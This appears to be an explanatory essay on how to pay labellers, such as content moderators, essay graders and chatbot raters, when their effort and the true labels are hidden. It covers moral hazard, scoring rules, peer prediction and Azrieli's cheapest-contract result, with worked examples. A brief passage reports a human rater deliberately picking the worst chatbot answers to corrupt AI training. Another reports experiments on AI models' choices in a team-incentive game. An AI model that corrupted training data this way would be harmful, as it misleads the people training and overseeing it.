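# Paying for effort when neither the work nor the right answer can be observed

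## The labelling problem and the terms it needs

Labelling means attaching a judgement to an item, such as whether a photograph breaks a website's rules, what grade an essay deserves, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Organisations buy these judgements in very large numbers, often from strangers whom they find online and may never hire again. In many cases the buyer cannot tell whether these people looked at the items at all, and she never learns which labels are correct. How to pay them so that they do the work is a question partly for contract theory, the branch of economics that studies pay when one side's actions are hidden, and partly for mechanism design, which studies rules that give people a reason to reveal what they know.

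*Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2016) describes a social media site to which users upload thousands of images a day. The site hires workers on an online labour platform to flag images that break its guidelines. Everyone knows that about 95% of the images are acceptable. Looking at an image takes time worth 0.02 to the worker and shows for certain whether it is acceptable. But a worker can also write "acceptable" without looking, which takes no effort and is right about 95% of the time. The site can't tell this answer from that of a worker who looked and found the image acceptable.

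Essay grading has the same difficulty. In online courses with hundreds of thousands of students, students grade one another's assignments. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that a course can screen its graders on assignments that staff have already marked. The screening shows who can grade well, but a student who grades the screening set carefully may be careless with the homework that follows.

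People who rate chatbot answers are in this position too. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for handing the work to an AI. Their reviewers look for indirect signs, such as repetitive wording or very fast completion, and are told not to rely on AI-detection software. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) deals with a case in which the employer supplies the shortcut by having a person check labels proposed by an AI model. If the model is rarely wrong, the checker can approve everything with minimal effort, and the payment needed to prevent this is inversely proportional to the model's error rate.

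### The terms

The *principal* is the person who wants the labels, sets the payment rule and pays. A *worker* is a person or AI model who can put effort into a task and then submits a label. (Some authors write "expert" or "agent" for the worker.) The *true label* is the correct answer to the task. The *prior* is the probability that the principal and the workers all assign to each possible true label before anyone looks at an item. In the moderation case it is 95% for "acceptable" and 5% for "objectionable". *Effort* is whatever is burdensome to the worker and makes his judgement more accurate, such as reading the essay to the end. His *signal* is what he then privately learns about the true label, and it may be wrong. His *report* is the label he submits, which need not match his signal.

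*Moral hazard* is the incentive problem that arises when someone pays for effort they cannot observe. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the classic treatment, in which the person paying, called the principal, cannot see effort but sees a result that depends on both effort and luck. For example, a machine's owner does not know how carefully a repairman worked, but she knows how long the machine ran before it broke down and can tie his pay to that. Holmstrom also showed that any additional information about the repairman's effort, however imperfect, can leave both parties better off.

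The buyer of labels has no counterpart to the machine's running time, which makes her problem harder than ordinary piecework, including piecework online. *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (2010) points out that when output is observable and closely tied to effort, a buyer can make shirking unprofitable simply by rejecting bad work. The buyer of labels can't do this, because a careless "acceptable" looks the same as a careful one.

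Under *limited liability* the worker never has to pay the principal, so the worst the principal can do is withhold the wage. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) describes this condition as standard in work on contracts. It largely holds online, because a worker who owes a fine can disappear from the platform. In Bohren and Kravitz's moderation example, a site that could levy large fines would get each image checked for an expected wage of 0.02, exactly the worker's cost. Without fines, the expected wage for a single image is at least 0.04, because a worker who guesses still has some chance of being paid, and honest work has to be worth more to the worker than guessing.

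### The order of events

The contract and the work unfold in five steps.

1. The principal announces the contract, a rule that turns reports into payments.
2. Each worker decides, out of the principal's sight, whether to spend effort.
3. Each worker receives a private signal, whose accuracy depends on that decision.
4. Each worker submits a report.
5. The principal pays according to the rule, using the reports and nothing else.

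The last step separates labelling from better-known problems like it. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the principal also announces a rule first, and the agent also chooses in private whether to buy a signal, but the payment depends on both the report and the truth, which is revealed later. The textbook model in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Moral Hazard and Incentives Contracts* likewise has an observable and verifiable outcome. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) has no such outcome. The principal pays as soon as the reports are in, so a contract is a list of non-negative payments, one for each combination of reports.

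A contract that pays a single worker based only on the label he reports cannot motivate him to look at the item. If there are two possible labels, the contract sets a payment for each, and the worker can collect the larger one without the effort of looking. To reward effort, the principal has to compare his report with something else, and the obvious candidate is a report on the same item from somebody else who also looked at it.

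Once she does that, each worker's pay depends on what another worker does, so the workers are playing a game. The usual prediction for a game is a *Nash equilibrium*. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* describes this informally as a situation in which each player's action is the best one given what he believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct. In labelling, a worker's action is his choice of whether to work and how to turn the signal into a report. The workers are in equilibrium if none of them could raise his average payoff by changing either part of his action, or both, while the others carry on as before.

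A game can have several equilibria. Suppose two colleagues have agreed to meet for lunch but forgotten to say where. If both go to the good café they are happy, and if both go to the bad one they are at least together. Each meeting is an equilibrium, since neither colleague gains by going elsewhere alone. The good café *Pareto dominates* the bad one, meaning that it gives every player at least as much and some player more. The definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the colleagues will end up there. In labelling, Pareto dominance compares only what the workers receive, so an equilibrium may suit all of them and still be worthless to the principal.

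### A running example

Suppose that each item has one of two true labels, A or B, and that both are equally likely. Effort costs a worker 1 per label and produces a signal that is correct with probability 0.8. Without effort, the worker bears no cost and has a signal that is correct with probability 0.5. Workers are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about their average pay minus the cost of their effort, and the principal cannot fine them. Given an item's true label, the workers' errors are independent.

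The published models differ from this example mainly in how they treat effort. Like the example, Dasgupta and Ghosh let a worker either work or not, and give an idle worker an accuracy of 0.5. Azrieli lets effort e vary continuously between 0 and 0.5, with accuracy 0.5 + e, so the example uses only e = 0 and e = 0.3. In Bohren and Kravitz, a worker who looks at the image learns the true label. With the example's accuracy of 0.8, diligent workers sometimes disagree, so the principal cannot treat a disagreement as proof that somebody shirked.

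Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If both are diligent, the probability of agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If one is lazy and guesses, it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two diligent workers | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| One diligent, one guessing | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agreement rate in the second row depends neither on how the lazy worker guesses nor on how accurate his partner is. If he writes A every time, his partner still matches him half the time, because her signals are A on half of all items. A partner with perfect accuracy would also match him on half the items. The diligent partner's effort therefore doesn't increase agreement, since she would match him just as often by guessing.

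The principal has to detect effort from the small difference between 0.68 and 0.5. Over 100 shared items she can expect 68 matches from a diligent pair and 50 from a pair with one guesser, but she can learn very little from a single match or mismatch. Working instead of guessing raises a worker's chance of a match by only 0.18, so a bonus for matching must be at least 1/0.18, or about 5.56, to cover an effort cost of 1.

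### Two ways to cheat

A worker can cheat by not working, by misreporting what he saw, or by doing both, which is often the most tempting. A contract has to deter all three. Azrieli shows why it is not enough to check each worker's effort on the assumption that he reports honestly. Suppose that label A is more likely than B beforehand, and that the principal could see the workers' signals but not their effort. Her cheapest contract would pay only when all the signals were A, because effort raises a worker's chance of seeing A. If she has to rely on reports instead, this contract fails, because everyone reports A without looking. In Azrieli's model, deterring this combined deviation makes the contract strictly more expensive whenever the prior is uneven. With equally likely labels, as in the running example, it adds no cost.

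Even someone who has done the work can be tempted to misreport. Suppose a diligent worker on the moderation site is now right only 80% of the time, and an image seems objectionable to him. Since 95% of images are fine, the chance that this one really is objectionable is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. A second diligent worker will see it as objectionable with a probability of only about 0.30. If the site pays a flat bonus for agreement, the first worker therefore does better to write "acceptable", and the site loses the signal it most needs. Paying more for a match on the rarer label can fix this.

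Workers in the running example don't face this temptation. A worker whose signal is A expects a diligent and honest partner to report A with probability 0.68, so reporting B instead would cut his chance of a match to 0.32. He therefore does better to report honestly, provided that his partner is working, and the remaining difficulty is getting anyone to work.

All of this assumes a worker who cares about money and effort but not about what happens to the labels. But one rater who had worked for various AI companies told Cox of either choosing answers at random without paying attention or deliberately picking the worst answer to spoil the training. Choosing at random is ordinary shirking, but better pay for accuracy might not stop the sabotage, since that rater wanted the labels to be wrong.

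### Why the truth may stay hidden

In each of these cases a true label exists. The principal cannot use it when the time comes to pay, and the reasons vary.

Sometimes the right answer becomes known too late to be used for payment. In Azrieli's example, an expert evaluates a proposal to reduce global warming, and decades may pass before anyone can say whether the evaluation was right. A principal could in theory withhold the fee until then, but few experts would accept that, and a worker hired for one afternoon on an online platform would not.

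More often the principal can find out the truth at once, but doing so takes as much effort as the work. To check whether a worker has put an image in the right category, somebody has to look at the image, which is the whole job. Bohren and Kravitz contrast this with a computer program, which can take far less effort to verify than to write. In an earlier paper, *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (2013), they add that a firm that could check labels cheaply would have had no reason to hire anyone. A principal can still check a few items, though Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that the fraction she can manage is too small to motivate effort on the rest. *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards*, a proposal from the research nonprofit Ought, concerns small contributions to a larger problem, where judging how much a contribution helped can even cost more than the contribution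 is worth.

In other cases there is no record that an outsider could verify. Azrieli mentions a pollster measuring public sentiment for a candidate and a referee judging a paper for a journal editor. The editor may well form a view of the referee's work, but she could not prove it to a third party. Lang (2023) notes that firms widely use subjective evaluations of employees because verifiable measures of performance are often unavailable. Such evaluations are better than nothing, but they are a poor basis for a promise to pay, because a principal who is the only judge of the work saves money whenever she calls it inadequate.

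## How this differs from paying for forecasts and from peer prediction

Several well-studied problems resemble the labelling problem, and each has its own solution. Whether a solution also works for labelling depends mostly on what the principal can observe when she pays.

| Problem | What the principal sees when she pays | What the worker needs a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | His report and the truth | Work, then report honestly |
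| Team production | The team's total output | Work |
| Standard peer prediction | Several people's reports on the same thing | Report honestly an opinion he already holds |
| Labelling | Several people's reports on the same thing | Work, then report honestly |

### The truth comes out later

Anyone can see the next day whether a rain forecast was right, so an employer can tie the forecaster's pay to its accuracy. Suppose the principal in the running example learns the true label of every item a week after the reports come in, and the workers are willing to wait for payment. She can then pay a bonus for each correct label. Working raises a worker's chance of being correct from 0.5 to 0.8, so a bonus of b adds 0.3b to his average pay. That covers his effort cost of 1 once b reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.33. At that bonus, a diligent worker is paid 80% of the time, so his expected pay is about 2.67.

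Because of limited liability, a diligent worker's average pay exceeds the cost of his effort by 1.67, which is also what a guesser would collect on average for doing nothing. If fines were allowed, the principal could pay 1.67 for a correct label and take 1.67 for a wrong one, and the diligent worker's average pay would exactly equal the cost of his effort.

When payment can depend on the truth, one worker per item is enough. Azrieli proves that the principal then gains nothing by also using other workers' reports, since these are only noisy estimates of the truth she now knows.

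The contract amounts to a choice of bets. *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem* (Zermeño Vallés, 2012) gives the example of a gambler who hires an expert to advise him on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. The best contract lets the expert choose between a payment due only if the Celtics win and one due only if the Lakers win. If the odds on the weaker team are generous, the expert may advise the gambler to back that team while choosing the payment that depends on the stronger one. In the running example, reporting A means choosing a payment of 3.33 that is due if the item turns out to be an A.

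The worker's pay has to depend on which report he chooses. A bonus for every item that turns out to be an A, whatever he reported, would give him no reason to work. Xia (2025) explains in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* that a careful producer changes what comes out of the factory, but an expert can't change the facts he is studying. His incentive comes only from the difference in pay between one report and another.

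A label doesn't show how confident the worker is, and he may be sure about one item and nearly undecided about the next. The principal could ask for a probability instead, but some ways of paying for it would lead him to misreport. Suppose she pays him the probability he gave to the label that turns out to be true. A worker who believes that an item is an A with probability 0.8, and who reports q, expects 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. This grows with q, so he reports 1 instead of 0.8.

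A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula that removes this temptation. Under such a rule, the worker maximises his expected payment by reporting the probability he really holds. In the quadratic rule, the score is twice the probability he gave to the true label, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities he reported. If he believes p and reports q, he expects

2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − q² − (1 − q)².

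The slope of this expression in q is 4(p − q), so it peaks at q = p. For a belief of 0.8, reporting honestly earns 0.68 on average and reporting certainty earns 0.60. The logarithmic rule, which scores him by the logarithm of the probability he gave to the true label, also rewards honesty. The principal can multiply any such score by a positive number, or add a constant to it, without changing which report is best, so she can scale it up until it compensates him for his effort.

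The flat bonus of 3.33 is a special case of paying by quadratic score. If the principal accepts only the reports 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.92 when the worker's report favors the right answer and −0.28 when it favors the wrong one. Adding 0.28 and multiplying by 2.78, the smallest factor that covers his effort cost, gives a payment of 3.33 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one.

When labels are unbalanced, the flat bonus can fail even if the true label is later revealed. On the moderation site, a diligent worker who is right 80% of the time does best to write "acceptable" even when an image looks objectionable to him. Looking therefore never changes his label, and a bonus for correct labels gives him no reason to look. Looking does change his probability that the image is acceptable, from 95% to either 98.7% or 82.6%. The quadratic rule rewards this change only slightly, raising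 his expected score from 0.905 to about 0.914. To cover an effort cost of 1, the principal would have to multiply the score by about 109.

Sometimes the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. If an expert advises against a project and the firm drops it, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, so his pay for that advice can't depend on whether it would have. Zermeño Vallés shows that it can then be optimal to undertake some projects that look unpromising, because only an undertaken project produces evidence on which to base his pay. A different problem arises when the worker can influence the outcome. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, the paper that introduced peer prediction, give the example of an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate, and so can always make the outcome agree with her rating by giving a bad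 one.

### Only the team's output is visible

The head of a team may know exactly how much the team produced without knowing how much each member contributed. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) proves that, in this case, no rule that divides all of the output among the members can make efficient effort an equilibrium. A member's effort is efficient when a little more of it would cost that member as much as it would add to output.

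Partners who split their output equally can work too little. If an extra hour of work by one of two partners produces 10 and he values his time at 7, the hour is worthwhile for the pair, but he gets only 5 for it and so doesn't work it. More elaborate rules for sharing out all the output fail too, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof. Suppose five partners are all working efficiently, and one of them slackens until output falls by 1. He saves himself about 1 in effort, so the rule has to cut his pay by about 1 to deter him. Output looks the same whoever slackened, so the rule has to cut everybody's pay by about 1, or about 5 in total. But a rule that always hands out all the output can cut total pay by only 1.

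An outsider who can withhold money solves the problem by promising each partner a bonus larger than his cost of effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. Holmstrom saw this as a role for the principal that economists had overlooked.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, rebuilt the team problem as a text game in which an AI model can give up a reward and pay a fee to uncover a hazard threatening another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra began to uncover the hazard when their share of the team's reward was close to the level that made doing so profitable. Fable 5 uncovered it in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

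Holmstrom's theorem does not constrain the buyer of labels, because she is outside the team and can withhold money. But she cannot observe an output on which to base a group bonus. The nearest substitute is agreement among the reports. Azrieli remarks that the cheapest contract for labelling resembles Holmstrom's group penalty, except that everybody loses their pay when the reports disagree rather than when output is low.

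### People who already have an opinion

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had in mind people who rate products, restaurants and sellers online. Someone who has eaten at a restaurant has an opinion of it whether or not anyone asks. She may keep a bad opinion to herself out of kindness or fear of retaliation, so the principal wants to give her a reason to report it.

Their method uses proper scoring rules to score each rater against the report of another person, the *reference rater*, whereas forecasting contracts apply those rules to a known outcome. In the model each product has a true quality, but nobody ever finds out what it is, and the principal has no information except the ratings. *Peer prediction* has since become the general name for payment schemes of this kind. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes peer prediction as a solution for settings in which the truth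 is unavailable or costly to obtain.

The principal does need to know the relevant probabilities. In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A rater has a good experience with a high-quality product 85% of the time and with a low-quality one 45% of the time, so 65% of all experiences are good.

1. A rater reports whether her experience was good or bad.
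2. The principal uses that report to calculate how likely the reference rater is to report a good experience. The probability is 0.71 if the first rater reported "good" and 0.54 if she reported "bad".
3. The reference rater reports.
4. The principal applies a proper scoring rule to the probability from step 2, treating the reference rater's report as the outcome.

A flat bonus for agreement would tempt a rater who had a bad experience to write "good", just as it tempts the moderator who sees an objectionable image to misreport it. Under the logarithmic rule, the rater earns −0.69 on average for an honest report and −0.75 for a dishonest one. The principal can add a constant to make the payments positive. Honest reporting is best for the rater as long as she trusts the principal's arithmetic and expects the reference rater to be honest, so she does not have to calculate anything herself.

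In the running example, the same method simplifies to a flat bonus for agreement. The two labels are symmetric, so every proper scoring rule yields one payment for a match and another for a mismatch. The principal can then add a constant that brings the mismatch payment to zero.

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, does not require the principal to know the statistics. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how everybody else will answer. She earns more if her prediction is accurate, and more if her answer is more common than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether people prefer red or white wine. If 40% answer "white" and the average prediction was 30%, "white" scores the logarithm of 40/30, about 0.29, while "red" scores the logarithm of 60/70, about −0.15.

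People expect to score well by answering honestly because their own tastes inform their guesses about others. A woman who prefers white wine has her own preference as extra evidence that white is popular. She therefore expects others to underestimate its popularity and her honest answer to score well. *Collective Revelation* contrasts ordinary scoring rules, which need an outcome to score against, with the truth serum, which uses predictions about other people instead. A preference for red or white wine has no later outcome to check, and no answer is correct for everyone. But Dasgupta and Ghosh object that the guarantee requires the number of respondents per question to grow without limit. A principal who pays for every label can afford only a few per item.

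### Accuracy as a choice

Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that in the earlier work, people form opinions in their ordinary lives, as a diner does about her soup, so the mechanism only has to get them to take part and be truthful. In labelling, "an agent makes a judgement only because it is part of her task". A moderator knows nothing about an image until he opens it, and how much he then learns depends on how carefully he looks. He therefore chooses his accuracy in private, whereas in the earlier models it is fixed.

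This changes the calculation in step 2. The principal can turn a report into a probability only if she knows how accurate the worker is. If a worker guesses and reports A, she will compute a 0.68 probability that his partner also reports A, when the correct probability is 0.5.

Dasgupta and Ghosh draw the line a little too sharply, though, because peer prediction can also apply to opinions that take effort to form. Miller and colleagues already discuss raters who have to spend effort, and mention that staff at the website Slashdot noticed moderators entering ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments. They prove that if acquiring an opinion has a fixed cost, the principal can make it worthwhile by multiplying all the scores by a large enough number. They also let raters get better information by drawing larger samples at a higher cost.

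But the proof assumes that the other raters work and report honestly, and multiplying the scores also raises the payments for lazy agreement. People who coordinate on always answering "good" save no effort when opinions take none to form, but in labelling they avoid the work. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore argue that it is even more important in labelling that blind agreement pays less than diligent honesty. Their mechanism subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

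Labelling is easier than surveying tastes in one respect, because each item has a true label and diligent workers are more likely than not to find it. In a survey of tastes, an honest person may know that she belongs to a minority, so agreement with others is a worse guide to honesty.

### Why one worker is not enough

If a single worker's payment depends only on the label he reports, he can report whichever label pays more without examining the item. A more complicated contract does no better if the principal learns nothing about the item except what the worker reports.

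Suppose a worker is paid w(r) for sending report r, whether r is a label, a probability or an essay. Let r* be the report that pays the most. If he makes the effort, he chooses his report based on the signal he sees, so his expected pay is an average of w(r) over the reports he might send, which is at most w(r*). Effort costs him 1, so working leaves him with at most w(r*) − 1, while sending r* without working leaves him with w(r*). So under any such rule, he is better off by at least 1 if he doesn't work. Higher pay doesn't help, because it raises both amounts equally. Fines don't help either, because the argument still holds when w(r) is negative.

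The principal might add follow-up questions, or pay for a batch of 100 items according to how many the worker labelled A. An idle worker can defeat these rules by tossing a coin for each item, treating the result as his signal, and doing whatever a diligent worker would have done with it. In the running example a diligent worker's signals are also A half the time, so the idle worker's reports have the same statistics. A principal who sees only the reports pays him the same on average, and he avoids the effort. This imitation fails only if the principal has outside information about the items that the coin cannot reproduce, such as knowing that two photographs in the batch are the same.

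Azrieli (2022), in *Delegated expertise*, describes motivating a single expert who can manipulate his report as "typically impossible". In a 2019 version of the paper, he treats this result as too clear to need a proof. He shows that hiring several experts makes it possible, but at least two have to work. If only one does, the others' reports bear no relation to the item, and the principal is no better off than with one expert.

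The proof uses two assumptions, and removing either one changes the answer.

The argument assumes that the worker can send any report he likes. Suppose instead that he tests each item with a machine that prints the result, and he cannot alter the printout. The machine is right 80% of the time if he uses it carefully and prints A or B at random if he doesn't. If 70% of items are A, a careful worker gets an A on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of items and a careless one on 50%. The principal can then get a single worker to take care by paying 1/0.12 = 8.33 for every printed A, at an expected cost of 5.17 per item. This works only because the labels are unbalanced. If they were equally likely, careful and careless workers would both get an A half the time, and Azrieli notes that the principal then needs a second expert even though she can verify every signal.

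The pay also has to depend only on the report. When the truth comes out later, an idle worker can still send any report he wants. The bonus of 3.33 works in that case because he doesn't know what the report will earn, and his coin flip is unrelated to the truth.

Xia's paper covers the case between knowing the truth and knowing nothing, where the principal has noisy evidence. In his example, a consultant predicts a new product's long-term profits, and the firm has to pay him after seeing only early sales. He proves that such evidence, however noisy, can be enough to motivate any learning the expert is capable of. With two possible labels, the evidence only has to be more likely to point to A when the truth is A than when the truth is B. In the running example, the principal could pay a bonus when the evidence matches the worker's report. If the evidence points to the true label with probability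 q and its errors are independent of the worker's, a diligent worker earns the bonus with probability 0.2 + 0.6q and a guesser with probability 0.5.

| Accuracy of the evidence (q) | Chance of a match with effort | Smallest sufficient bonus | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 4.17 | 3.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 6.67 | 4.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 16.67 | 9.33 |
| 0.51 | 0.506 | 166.67 | 84.33 |

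At q = 0.5 the evidence is worthless, so no bonus can induce effort. When q is just above 0.5, a large enough bonus could in theory induce effort, but few principals would pay that much.

Other properties of the evidence matter besides its accuracy. Xia compares two sources. The first points to A with probability 0.7 when the truth is A and 0.3 when it is B. For the second, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2. The second source gives slightly stronger evidence than the first when it points to A but weaker evidence when it points to B, so neither is better for every purpose. Xia shows that motivating an expert always costs less with the first source, because the cost depends on how far apart the two readings are. In the running example, the expected pay is 5.17 with the first source and 6.06 with the second.

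A colleague who labels the same item also provides noisy evidence, with an accuracy of 0.8 if he works and 0.5 if he doesn't. Early sales figures are equally informative whatever the consultant earns, but the colleague's accuracy depends on his own pay, because it affects whether he works. The principal can judge the colleague's work only by comparing it with that of the worker he is supposed to check.

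## The cheapest contract that pays for agreement

One way out of this circle is to have two workers label the same item and promise each a bonus if their labels match. In the running example, the smallest bonus that makes working worthwhile is 5.56, provided the other worker works too. Two diligent workers match 68% of the time, so each earns 3.78 on average, compared with 2.67 if the principal could see the truth before paying.

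The 3.78 consists of the effort cost of 1 and a *rent* of 2.78, the money the principal pays beyond the cost of the work. The rent equals what a guesser collects on average when his colleague works. When the principal can see the right answer, the rent is only 1.67, which accounts for the whole difference of 1.11 in average pay.

Here too, fines would remove the rent. If the principal paid a diligent worker 2.78 for a match and fined him 2.78 for a mismatch, the worker would earn 2.78 × (0.68 − 0.32) = 1 on average, no more than if the principal could observe the right answer.

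The principal's cost per item rises by much more than 1.11, from 2.67 when she can observe the truth to 7.56 when she can't, because she now has to hire two people. Her accuracy stays at 80%, since the second label never gives her a good reason to overrule the first.

Some buyers already pay this way. Azrieli points to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform where a buyer can give the same task to several workers and pay only those whose answers match. In 2013 a US National Science Foundation programme had grant applicants rank one another's proposals, and moved each applicant's own proposal up or down according to how closely their ranking matched the overall one.

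### Azrieli's model

A flat bonus for a match is only one possible contract. The principal could pay more for a match on A than for a match on B, pay something for a mismatch, or hire five workers and reward whoever is in the majority. Azrieli finds the cheapest contract of all, in a model where workers also choose how hard to work.

The principal hires n workers to label one item as A or B, and A is at least as likely as B to be correct. Worker i chooses an effort eᵢ between 0 and 0.5, which gives him an accuracy of 0.5 + eᵢ. The effort costs him c(eᵢ), where c(0) = 0 and each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. The rest is as in the running example.

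A contract *implements* a set of effort levels if exerting them and reporting honestly is an equilibrium. Azrieli proves that a contract succeeds if it passes three tests:

1. The worker can't gain by working slightly less or slightly more. At the intended effort, a little more accuracy must add as much to his average pay as it adds to his cost. The extra cost per unit of accuracy is his *marginal cost*, c′(e).
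2. He can't gain by doing nothing and always reporting A.
3. He can't gain by doing nothing and always reporting B.

Suppose there are two workers and an even prior, and that the contract pays x_A for a match on A, x_B for a match on B, and nothing for a mismatch. The tests for worker 1 are then

e₂(x_A + x_B) = c′(e₁),

(¼ + e₁e₂)(x_A + x_B) − c(e₁) ≥ ½x_A,

(¼ + e₁e₂)(x_A + x_B) − c(e₁) ≥ ½x_B.

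Two honest workers match on A with probability ¼ + e₁e₂, and on B with the same probability. The right-hand sides are ½x_A and ½x_B because an idle worker who always writes the same label matches his colleague half the time.

These tests also rule out every other way of cheating. Because the cost of accuracy rises ever more steeply, a worker who doesn't gain from working slightly less doesn't gain from working much less either. A worker who plans to write A whatever he sees has no use for a signal, so he might as well do nothing, which the second test covers. Someone could also do the work and then report the opposite of what he saw. In the running example, an honest worker is right 80% of the time and earns 3.78, while one who reverses his signals is right 20% of the time and earns 1.78. A guesser is right 50% of the time, so he earns the average of the two, 2.78. If reversing paid more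 than honesty, guessing would too, and the tests already exclude that.

### Why only full agreement earns money

Azrieli's main theorem is that the cheapest contract pays a worker only when all n reports are the same.

To see why, suppose the principal promises to pay a worker if a particular event happens. The more likely the event is when everybody works, the more the promise costs on average. It motivates the worker only to the extent that the event is more likely when he works than when he guesses. The table applies this to one of the three workers in the running example, when the other two are diligent.

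| What the other two report | Probability if he works | Probability if he guesses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with him | 0.52 | 0.34 | +0.18 |
| They disagree with each other | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Both contradict him | 0.16 | 0.34 | −0.18 |

When a worker's two peers disagree, their reports cancel out and reveal nothing about the true label, so paying him then gives him no incentive to work. Paying him when both contradict him rewards guessing. The principal should therefore pay only when all three agree. In larger groups, a lopsided majority also gives some information about the label, but unanimity gives the most, so paying for unanimity buys the most effort per unit of expected pay.

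Azrieli proves this with a standard technique for minimising a cost under linear constraints. He calculates a lower bound on the cost of any contract that passes the three tests, then shows that his contract costs exactly that much.

Under this contract, a larger group makes each worker cheaper to motivate.

| Workers | Bonus if all agree | Chance that all agree | Expected pay per worker | Total |
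|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.56 | 0.68 | 3.78 | 7.56 |
| 3 | 5.56 | 0.52 | 2.89 | 8.67 |
| 4 | 6.61 | 0.41 | 2.72 | 10.88 |
| 5 | 8.17 | 0.33 | 2.68 | 13.40 |

As the group grows, expected pay per worker approaches 2.67, its value when the truth is known, because a large group of colleagues who all agree is almost certainly right. The third worker adds only 1.11 to total expected pay, barely more than the cost of his effort, because his label makes the other two cheaper to motivate. He also raises the principal's accuracy from 80% to about 90%, since she can now follow the majority.

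The drawback is that a worker in a group of five goes unpaid two-thirds of the time, usually because somebody else made a mistake. Risk-neutral workers don't mind this, but most people would. Azrieli finds that for groups of three or more risk-averse workers, the cheapest contract typically also pays a worker in some cases of partial agreement, which protects him from other people's errors but not from his own bad luck.

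### What it costs not to see the truth

With an even prior and two workers, the cost of the cheapest contract follows from a short calculation. The workers match with probability ½ + 2e₁e₂, so each unit of extra effort by worker 1 raises that probability by 2e₂. To make him choose e₁, the bonus b has to satisfy 2e₂b = c′(e₁). His expected pay is the bonus times the probability of a match:

c′(e₁) × [1/(4e₂) + e₁].

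Suppose effort costs e²/2, so its marginal cost is e, and both workers choose the same e. The bonus for agreement is then ½, and each worker's expected pay is ¼ + e². If pay can depend on the truth, the principal instead pays a bonus for each correct label. Effort raises accuracy one for one, so this bonus equals the marginal cost e, and expected pay is (½ + e)e.

| Effort e | Accuracy | Cost of effort | Pay if the truth is known | Pay if only reports are known |
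|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gap is widest when workers exert the least effort. Both kinds of pay include e² as the reward for effort, plus half the bonus, which a guesser would also collect. When the principal knows the truth and asks for little effort, she can offer a small bonus, so a guesser gets little. When she knows only the reports, she can't shrink the bonus, because workers who exert little effort are poor checks on each other. Two workers with an effort of 0.1 match 52% of the time, hardly more than two guessers. A colleague with an effort of 0.5 always reports the truth, so comparing a worker's report with his is as good as knowing the truth.

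At an effort of 0.3, these workers are as accurate as those in the running example, but their pay is 7.6 times their effort cost instead of 3.8 times. In the running example a worker either works or doesn't, so the bonus has to cover only the average cost of accuracy. Azrieli's workers can skip just the last bit of effort, which is the most costly, so the bonus has to cover the marginal cost. With this cost function, that is exactly twice the average.

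With this cost function, the bonus is ½ in every row, and at that bonus each worker's best effort equals whatever his colleague chooses, so the bonus alone doesn't determine how hard the pair will work. But Azrieli proves that for several other kinds of cost function, the cheapest contract leaves only one positive level of effort that honest workers can settle on.

An uneven prior makes a hidden truth far more expensive. When the principal can pay according to the truth, Azrieli's formula for expected pay, (½ + e)c′(e), doesn't contain the prior, so in the running example she pays 2.67 however common label A is. When she has only two workers' reports, the cheapest contract looks like this:

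| Share of items that are A | Pay for a match on A | Pay for a match on B | Expected pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.56 | 5.56 | 3.78 |
| 70% | 5.03 | 8.20 | 4.12 |
| 90% | 8.02 | 22.84 | 6.94 |
| 95% | 13.45 | 45.03 | 11.36 |
| 99% | 57.80 | 222.78 | 46.89 |

The 95% row describes the moderation site if its diligent workers are right 80% of the time and effort costs 1. An idle worker who always writes "acceptable" matches a diligent colleague on 77% of images. To make looking at the images worthwhile, the site has to pay a lot for a match on "objectionable". That makes it tempting to always write "objectionable", so the site also has to raise the payment for a match on "acceptable". At the payments in the table, both kinds of idle worker earn 10.36, the same as a diligent worker earns after subtracting the cost of effort.

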